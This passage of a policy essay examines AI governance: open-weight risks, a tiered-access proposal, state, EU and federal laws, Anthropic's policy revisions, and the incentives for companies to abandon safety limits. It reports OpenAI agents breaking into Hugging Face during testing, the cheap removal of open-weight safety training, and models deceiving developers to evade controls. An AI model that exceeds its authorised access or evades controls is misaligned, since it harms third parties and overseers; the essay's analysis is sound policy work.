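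Suspicious activity could therefore continue for about an hour. Stopping it then might interrupt an attack like GPT-6.2 Astra's on the AISI network, which typically took 15.4 hours, but an agent could copy a file or delete a database in much less time.

OpenAI's framework already required safeguards against unauthorised behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for cybersecurity, but it is unclear whether an evaluation with 1,200 agents counts as deployment. A clearer rule would apply as soon as a model can run code or reach a network, whatever the developer calls the activity.

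### Models that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's parameters removes most of these controls. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that other people can retrain a downloaded copy, connect it to tools and pass on the result without the developer's knowledge.

Users of an open-weight model can remove its safety training cheaply. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing power. The cost may be different for current models. Users can sometimes retrain a hosted model to remove its protections too, but the company hosting it can detect this and revoke their access.

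A safety test of the published version is therefore weak evidence about the altered versions people will use. A cautious regulator applying the rule c ≤ C(s) would assume the safeguards s are absent and ask whether the model would still be acceptable, even after someone had trained it further in a dangerous skill.

Many models would pass, and open weights let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and study them, all without relying on a handful of companies. In 2024 a US government agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended preparing to act if capabilities grew.

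Open-weight models also affect what a limit on hosted models can achieve. If an open-weight developer matches a restricted model's hacking skills eight months later, the restriction has delayed access by only eight months. The delay could still be valuable if defenders with early access use it to find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.

### A ceiling and three tiers of access

Toh and Jain propose combining a ceiling on capability with three tiers of access. Anyone could use Tier 1 models, which would have limited abilities and be intended for learning. Tier 2 models would be for research and development, with registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 would contain the most capable models. Only vetted organisations could use them, and nobody could publish their parameters.

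A model would receive a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four measures: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest tier would apply. Consider a coding assistant of moderate capability that works for days with authority to change a company's systems. Even if its developer markets it for education, it could be in Tier 3 because of its autonomy:

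T = max(2, 3, 1, 1) = 3

The proposal also has two limits:

C ≤ Cmax and X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

Cmax is the capability above which nobody should build or deploy a model. X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloads, and B is the broadest access permitted. B falls as capability, autonomy or the consequences of failure increase, and reaches zero at Cmax. An A320 has similar limits. Its maximum operating speed is 350 knots, which no flap position can raise, and the limits are lower when the flaps are out.

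Toh and Jain specify the direction of each relationship but not its size, and their curves are illustrative. They suggest B could be the broadest access at which expected harm stays within a regulator's tolerance. Setting B this way would require an estimate of expected harm, and the plausible estimates in the earlier example of biological misuse differed by a factor of several hundred.

The tiers could also be stricter than they first appear. Agents that work for long periods with delegated authority would move towards Tier 3, although many businesses might want them for routine work. GPT-6 Astra would presumably be in Tier 3 too, so general users would lose access to it. Toh and Jain would restrict the whole model, whereas OpenAI restricts its most dangerous functions and relies on filters to enforce this.

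Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign tiers. Developers could do it quickly, but without independent verification. Legislators could set thresholds with more authority, but they would act slowly and the thresholds would be coarse. Toh and Jain prefer that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers, while an international organisation publishes common criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols.

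Britain's AISI has much of the expertise this would need, but neither it nor the smaller US testing centre can block a release. The IETF is a doubtful model because its standards are voluntary. Companies follow them largely because equipment that doesn't comply may fail to communicate with everyone else's. An AI developer that ignored the access tiers wouldn't face that problem and might gain customers.

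No institute could vet every user itself, so it would probably have to divide the work with the companies that host the models. The institute could define the tiers, test the models and inspect the records, while the companies checked identities and kept logs. Governments would still need to give the institute legal power over companies that refused to cooperate.

Toh and Jain acknowledge that their system would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands, that parameters leak, and that some developers abroad would publish regardless. They expect it to make the uncontrolled spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it. The access tiers would also have done little to stop the July break-in, because OpenAI's agents were already inside the company that would have controlled access.

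## What can the law do when an AI developer exceeds a limit?

In the United States, a state can seek a fine against a frontier AI developer that breaks a limit the developer itself published, but no law gives a regulator general power to stop the release of a dangerous model. The European Union has such a power over models on its market. The US government reviews some models before release, under a voluntary framework that it has not published. Three bills in Congress would let the government block them.

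### Publishing, following and obeying a limit

A law can require a developer to publish a limit, to follow its own published limit, or to obey a limit set by government. Suppose a developer announces that any model scoring above 60 on a test of hacking skill must have a certain safeguard. Its next model scores 65, and the developer releases it without the safeguard.

- Under a duty to publish, the developer has done nothing illegal unless it lies about the release.
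- Under a duty to follow its own limit, it has broken the law, although it might have avoided this by raising the limit to 70 beforehand.
- Under a duty to obey a government limit of 60, it has broken the law whatever its own document says.

Only the duty to obey fully resembles a flap placard. The duty to follow partly resembles one, because pilots also have to obey a number that a company chose. But the regulator has approved the manufacturer's number, and the manufacturer cannot change it without going back to the regulator.

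### What the laws in force require

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 in 2026. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Power to stop deployment |
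|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Publish a safety framework and have an outsider audit compliance every year | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
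| EU AI Act | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The three state laws rely on the duties to publish and to follow. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was a limit set by government, though a vague one. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the prohibition.

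Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to federal securities law. A company selling shares must describe the risks truthfully, but the government does not decide whether the shares are a good investment. Illinois similarly requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risk and leaves the public to judge the result. The comparison is imperfect because an investor who misjudges the risk loses their own money, while a cyberattack can harm people who never used the model.

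John Bailey defends this approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks.

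### Proving that a developer broke its own rules

A state that enforces companies' promises may discourage precise ones. Suppose one developer promises that its filter will block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and another promises an "appropriate" filter. If both filters block 95 per cent, the public is equally exposed to both. But only the first developer has clearly broken its framework, and its lawyers will probably suggest a vaguer promise next time.

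The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI failed to publish promised risk assessments shows how such a case might arise. It is fairly easy to prove that a document is missing, but it would be much harder to prove that Astra's safeguards did not "sufficiently" reduce the risk, because OpenAI's framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI. Only the attorney general, not The Midas Project, can enforce Senate Bill 53.

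The law can also target false statements about compliance. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that a large developer in Illinois may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that releases a model without a promised safeguard may have broken one rule, and it may have broken a second if it claims to have added the safeguard.

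An attorney general also has to find out about the breach. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). With yearly audits, a breach can go unnoticed for months, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Employees can report a breach sooner. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers in Illinois must let staff report concerns anonymously, give those staff monthly updates and send quarterly summaries to the company's directors. New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

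PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on 8 December that a new California bill would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. An auditor who works there every day could notice a missing safeguard before the company releases a model rather than at the end of the year.

### When a breach counts as an incident

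In aviation, flying above VFE is an exceedance even if nothing breaks. State AI laws define a reportable incident more narrowly. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* gives examples of a "critical safety incident", such as unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The examples do not include releasing a model above a threshold without the promised safeguards, or a theft of parameters that has not yet hurt anyone, although the thief could misuse the parameters years later.

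OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but no deaths or injuries have been reported. Whether California's definition covers the break-in might therefore depend on whether the agents' behaviour amounted to deceiving OpenAI. A regulator that hears only about breaches that cause serious harm misses most of the kind of information that airlines get from small exceedances.

In California, a developer must report an incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and tell the authorities within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

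### How far a fine deters

The maximum penalties are small compared with a leading developer's revenue. The table shows how long a hypothetical company with $30 billion in annual revenue would take to bring in the amount of each penalty. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it back |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 18 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | 53 minutes |
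| FRONTIER Act, July text, a violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 9 hours |
| EU AI Act | $900 million | 11 days |

Suppose releasing a model early would bring the company an extra G in profit, the fine is F, and the chance of having to pay it is q. On money alone, the fine deters the company only if:

q × F > G

If the early release is worth $100 million to the company, a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. A $900 million fine would deter it if the chance of having to pay were above about 11 per cent.

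The size of a single fine understates the effect of the state laws. A prosecutor may be able to prove several violations, and a company publicly found to have broken its safety promises could lose customers and staff. Most companies also obey laws without calculating the fine each time. But a company, unlike a pilot, may suffer much less from a breach than the people it endangers.

Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a violation counts separately, so the penalty depends on how long the violation lasts instead of on revenue. This gives a developer a reason to correct a breach quickly, much as a pilot should slow down as soon as the alarm sounds. A single fine gives no such reason once the company has paid it.

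### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act is the closest thing in force to a government limit. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must reduce that risk, regardless of what it has committed to in its own framework. If the European Commission has serious concerns after evaluating the model, it can ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

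The EU AI Act sets no limit on how capable a model may be. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory decides which risks are acceptable and commits to proceed only if its model stays within those limits. The Commission can disagree afterwards, but the signatory does not need its approval first, so the Commission is more like a regulator that can ground an aircraft than one that certifies it.

A recall cannot remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The recall power also applies only to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only inside its American offices.

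### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A state can argue that harm was foreseeable without proving that OpenAI broke its framework. It can ask what a careful company would have expected to happen when it gave so many agents hacking tools and turned off their usual safeguards. The state does not have to establish which capability threshold the model had reached or whether testing counts as "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's published framework could still be useful evidence, because it records which dangers the company already knew about.

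A lawsuit like this can address conduct that no published limit covers, which matters when those limits may omit the worst risks. But the state can sue only after someone has been harmed, and courts can take years to decide, by which time the developer will have released several more models.

### A federal limit that outsiders cannot read

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told several federal agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, to set up the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Developers can submit models before release and, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, ask the government whether the framework covers a model. They can also work with the government to give trusted partners early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can improve their defences.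 The order's instructions to prosecutors concern people who use AI to break into computer systems, not developers who release a model too soon.

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with industry the next day. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it.

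In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* that the public did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. It was also unclear whether developers could still share their models with foreign governments. If they could not, Britain's AISI could lose access to some of the models it tests.

Conner describes the arrangement as licensing in practice, although it is voluntary on paper. Hashim and colleagues similarly write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A company that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. If officials quietly ask it to wait, it may also have little to appeal, because a court can review a formal refusal much more easily than a conversation.

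There are security reasons for the secrecy. A published threshold for hacking could show hostile governments which abilities worry US agencies most, and details of the tests could reveal unfixed flaws. Developers could also tune a model to score just below a known limit, and test questions could leak into training data.

These reasons justify hiding the tests more than they justify hiding the limit. A pilot can read VFE on a placard without seeing the manufacturer's load calculations. The government could likewise publish the level of ability that triggers a review, say who makes the decision and explain how a company can challenge it, while keeping the test questions secret. It could put a few especially sensitive details in a classified annex.

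An unpublished limit is also difficult to enforce. US administrative law generally prevents an agency from penalising someone under a rule that it should have published but didn't, unless that person actually knew of the rule. Companies that have read the framework would know of the limit, but a new developer might not, so the government could find it hardest to penalise the developers it knows least about. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials treat similar models alike.

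### Three bills in Congress

Each of the three main bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in what a developer would have to do before releasing a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
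| What a developer must do | Follow its own framework | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Meet safety standards set by government |
| Who assesses the developer or its models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Nearest match in aviation | A manual that the regulator has not approved | A type certificate | A certificate and an operating limit |

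The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Trahan has since revised, has the most detailed enforcement provisions. A large developer would have to publish a framework that identifies its risk thresholds, comply with it and pay for a yearly audit. The developer could change the framework, but would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change. It could therefore raise a threshold and release a model the next day, before publishing its justification.

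The US attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction ordering the developer to comply with the law. Because the developer must follow its own framework, a court might be able to order it not to deploy a model that the framework rules out. State attorneys general who opted in to receive incident reports could bring the same cases.

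The July text also defines incidents more broadly than the state laws do. A developer would have to report, within 72 hours, any loss of control of a model or theft of its parameters, even if nobody was hurt. That definition would probably have covered the July break-in.

The same text defines an acceptable level of protection as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 2 per cent annual chance of causing $1 trillion in damage:

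0.02 × $1,000 billion = $20 billion

The benefits are larger than the expected damage, so the model passes. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected damage is $100 billion and the model fails. Weighing benefits stops a regulator from banning a valuable model because of a remote danger. But nobody can yet reliably tell a 2 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one. The test would also allow a more useful model to be more dangerous, whereas an aircraft manufacturer that wants a higher flap speed limit has to make the flap stronger first.

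Under the July text, the new regulator would have narrow rulemaking power, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It would have 180 days to issue rules on what frameworks must contain, who may assess developers and which changes to a model count as substantial. Requiring minimum contents for frameworks would at least make it harder for a company to escape its duties by promising almost nothing.

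Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Its approval requirement would reverse the usual burden of proof. Under the state laws, an attorney general has to show that a developer broke a promise, whereas a licensing system requires the developer to show that its model deserves approval, and to wait if the evidence is unclear. Licensing is safer if the regulator is competent and well staffed, but a slow regulator could delay harmless models.

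Only the SAFE AI Act would set binding safety standards and put government evaluators inside companies. The evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, so the limit would apply before customers saw the model. The draft would also allow limits on capability growth and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That liability could help a victim like Hugging Face recover its losses without waiting for a regulator to act.

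The government's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the power targets models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". During those 18 months, the government could halt a model in an obvious emergency but would have no standards in force for judging an ordinary release.

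### Anthropic's remedies

Anthropic proposes fines that rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, so that a company could not earn back the penalty in minutes. Each developer would also certify every year that it had complied with its framework, and would face penalties for a material misrepresentation. A prosecutor could use the certificate as evidence of what the company had claimed.

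For the most serious cases, Anthropic suggests that an agency could seek fines for deploying a model with inadequate protection, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. In aviation, the immediate priority is the aeroplane that is flying too fast. A ban on further models, by contrast, would leave the dangerous one in service, though it could still put heavy pressure on a company that needs to release its next product.

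Anthropic also wants to limit the agency's power, and one of its suggestions is to make the agency go to court instead of imposing remedies itself. This would protect developers from politically motivated orders, but an ordinary lawsuit would be far too slow if a model were helping people make weapons. Anthropic therefore suggests speeding up such cases or allowing temporary restrictions that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. For example, the agency might restrict a model immediately and then have 30 days to persuade a judge.

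Another proposed safeguard would require the agency to hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and would let developers ask a court for a quick review. Both protections would require a record of how the agency had treated other models. Airlines can easily compare how aircraft are treated because the limits for each type are public.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer that complied with a federal law and passed every federal review could still face a state lawsuit like California's.

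## Does a published limit bind the company that wrote it?

A published limit binds the company that wrote it only loosely, because the company can rewrite it. California requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but a developer can loosen its framework before it releases a model. Until then, the pressure to keep its word comes mainly from its reputation, its staff and its expectations about competitors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of these frameworks and has had nine versions, so it is the best test of how long such a promise lasts.

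### From a promise to a recommendation

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not meet the safety procedures for the next level. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this wording in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* to show how firm the promise sounded.

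Anthropic's policy included an exception from the start. Williams and Freund describe how it was broadened in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

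In May 2025 Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards and changed a footnote so that the Level 3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Until then, according to Anthropic, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it, though the change may have been reasonable, since a skilled employee with authorised access is very hard to stop.

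Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite.

| | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Dropped | The commitment to pause; the detailed ladder of future safety levels; radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk category |
| Turned into recommendations for the whole industry | A "strong argument" that a model will not cause catastrophe; security against theft by states |
| Kept | Level 3 safeguards; an officer responsible for the policy; anonymous reporting by staff; a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures |
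| Added | A Risk Report every three to six months; a public list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap; outside review of some reports; commitments that depend on competitors |

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1 said explicitly that the company remained free to pause. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), changed the threshold for automated research. It replaced the 2018 to 2024 baseline with a comparison that includes the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI. That makes the threshold harder to reach if progress had already sped up for other reasons. But the new wording also counts acceleration that Anthropic only expects, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

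### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on every developer's models. If one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

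Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a second argument, about honesty. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, which gave the company a strong reason to find that the model had not. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but said he had felt the pressure.

The thresholds were also less clear than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. The tests don't show that the risk is high either, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. A pause based on such evidence might not have persuaded anyone else to pause. Some safeguards that the higher levels seemed to require may also have been unachievable. The research organisation RAND describes its top security standard, meant to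 stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

Later events give Karnofsky's argument about honesty some support. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic still said that its best model had not crossed the old threshold for automated research. In November it declared, based on a forecast, that it had met the new one, which calls for more monitoring, security research and outside review but no pause. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before that declaration, Anthropic said that this particular model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic may have found the admission easier because its consequences were milder, but its models had also improved a great deal since February.

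Anthropic has met at least one of the softer goals, which was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme. It did so in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

### What the critics say

Critics reply that a limit is worthless if the company moves it whenever it gets close. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of Anthropic, who says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. One employee, Evan Hubinger, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant that the policy showed where the limits were, not that they would never change. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but it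 benefited from the impression that the promise was firm, because people who worried about AI were more willing to work there or support it.

Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, which he calls unworkable. He objects that Anthropic made the promise at all, and thinks it should answer for breaking it. On this view, breaking the promise makes Anthropic's future promises less credible. If Anthropic someday offers to slow down in return for a competitor doing the same, the competitor will have less reason to believe it.

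Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then came to a more favourable view. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause, and so fall behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding.
- It could drop the promise openly and offer more disclosure in return.

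Williams and Freund preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worried that Anthropic would be assessing its own work, and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the disclosure. They also pointed out that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's proposal to let the government block releases, made about four months after the rewrite, partly meets that criticism.

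Since dropping the promise, Anthropic has paused several times. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it also held back the general release of new models while it improved its misuse filters, and limited its own staff's use of another model.

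Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next model is the most interesting case because no incident prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a real sacrifice. Whether six weeks is long enough is debatable, but a purely commercial company would probably have given up less time. The delay also weakens the claim that a company cannot slow down alone. However, Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and its policy would have allowed it not to delay at all.

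### When a competitor ignores the limit

Three leading developers mention competitors in their frameworks, but they draw different conclusions from what competitors do.

| Developer | What competitors do | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own requirements, under conditions |
| Google | Fail to adopt similar security measures | Warns that its own measures then bring less benefit |
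| Anthropic | Fall clearly behind | Must delay its most capable models until it can make a strong argument that they are safe |
| Anthropic | All have strong safeguards for similar models | Must match them, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic | Adopt one better safeguard at a reasonable cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must even then stay more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it. The clause may not last, because OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August.

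According to a summary by ConductAtlas, Google holds that its security measures have their full effect only if the industry adopts them widely. In an earlier framework, Google went further and said that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI starts from a high standard that it may lower, while Anthropic starts from a lower one and makes two promises to raise it, both with demanding conditions. The first applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which is unlikely if the leaders are only a few months apart. The second applies only if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from the duty to delay.

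An aircraft manufacturer has no such clause. To raise a flap speed limit, it has to prove that the flaps can carry the extra load and get the regulator's approval. A competitor's weak flaps would not reduce the load on the manufacturer's flaps. The competitor has to satisfy the same rules, so the manufacturer loses little by obeying them.

With AI, a competitor's conduct can affect the risk. This is a fair reason to consider competitors, but it doesn't explain why the developer should make the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps choose the board's members. The company doesn't have to publish a new version of the policy until the day it takes effect.

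### Why two companies might both abandon a limit they prefer

Suppose two AI companies that have published the same limit share $20 billion a year in profit. If only one abandons the limit, it releases its models sooner and takes $6 billion of the other's profit. Each company that abandons the limit also causes $12 billion in expected harm. Lawsuits and lost public trust cost each of the two companies $3 billion of that, and people outside the industry bear the other $6 billion.

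The table gives each company's profit in billions of dollars.

| | B keeps the limit | B abandons the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A 10, B 10 | A 1, B 13 |
| **A abandons the limit** | A 13, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

If B keeps the limit, A earns $13 billion by abandoning it and $10 billion by keeping it. If B abandons it, A earns $4 billion by abandoning it too and $1 billion by keeping it. A is therefore $3 billion better off abandoning the limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both abandon it and earn $4 billion each, although both would rather have kept it and earned $10 billion each, and outsiders lose another $12 billion.

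The result depends on who suffers the harm. If each company had to bear the full $12 billion in harm it caused, abandoning the limit alone would earn it $4 billion instead of $10 billion, and both companies would keep the limit. Airline pilots are closer to this position because they are on board. Aircraft manufacturers are not on board, but investigators can usually trace a crash to a particular aircraft, and the manufacturer's customers will notice. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may not know which model the attacker used.

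A penalty can change the choice if its expected cost is more than the $3 billion a company gains by abandoning the limit. If a regulator catches only half of all breaches, the fine must be above $6 billion. The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only A faces it, A keeps the limit, B abandons it, and A ends up with $1 billion.

Verification alone would not help if the companies made this choice only once, since each would abandon the limit even if it knew what the other was doing. It helps when they compete year after year and each can respond to the other. Suppose each keeps the limit until it discovers that the other has cheated, then abandons it for good. A cheat gains $3 billion a year until the other finds out, and afterwards earns $6 billion a year less than if both had kept the limit. If p is the chance that the two are still competing when the cheating comes to light,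 and that competition is equally likely to end in any year, honesty pays when:

3(1 − p) < 6p, so p > 1/3

If the competition has a 60 per cent chance of continuing each year, p is 0.6 when cheating takes one year to discover, and both companies should keep the limit. When discovery takes three years, p is about 0.22 and a company gains by cheating. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the delay. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access", according to Johnson, but it would need the same assurance about its competitors.

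Karnofsky doubts that the real situation looks like this, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If B is such a company and believes the harm is imaginary, it expects to earn $10 billion whether both companies keep the limit or both abandon it, so it sees nothing to gain from an agreement. It also expects to gain the full $6 billion by abandoning the limit, so the penalty has to be twice as large.

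Amodei relies on companies being rewarded for keeping the limit. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If a good reputation brought in staff and customers worth more than $3 billion a year, each company would keep the limit without a regulator. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But writing a framework costs far less than delaying a model, so their doing so is weak evidence that they would also copy a pause.

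### What an industry can do for itself

Companies in other dangerous industries have sometimes policed each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports privately to the companies' leaders. The operators had a strong reason to cooperate, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Their insurer also considers the institute's ratings, so a bad rating costs an operator money.

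The institute still needed a regulator's backing. It repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant did not improve enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year.

Aviation has a similar body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines, manufacturers and unions study safety data and agree on voluntary improvements. The risk of death on US commercial flights fell by about 83 per cent in the decade to 2008, and the team probably contributed to that. But the FAA is a member, and the airlines and manufacturers already had to meet the agency's rules.

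AI developers could copy the inspections, the private comparisons and the link to insurance. The Frontier Model Forum already gives them a place to agree on testing methods. Restraint would be harder to copy, because an AI developer that delays a model might lose customers to a competitor. Most US nuclear operators in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they kept their customers when they closed a reactor for repairs.

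Anthropic suggests that independent bodies could review developers' safety arguments on a voluntary basis for now, but it thinks outside governance of every relevant developer would probably be best. OpenAI has also said that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Antitrust law gives the companies another reason to involve the government, because competitors may break that law if they agree among themselves to delay their products.
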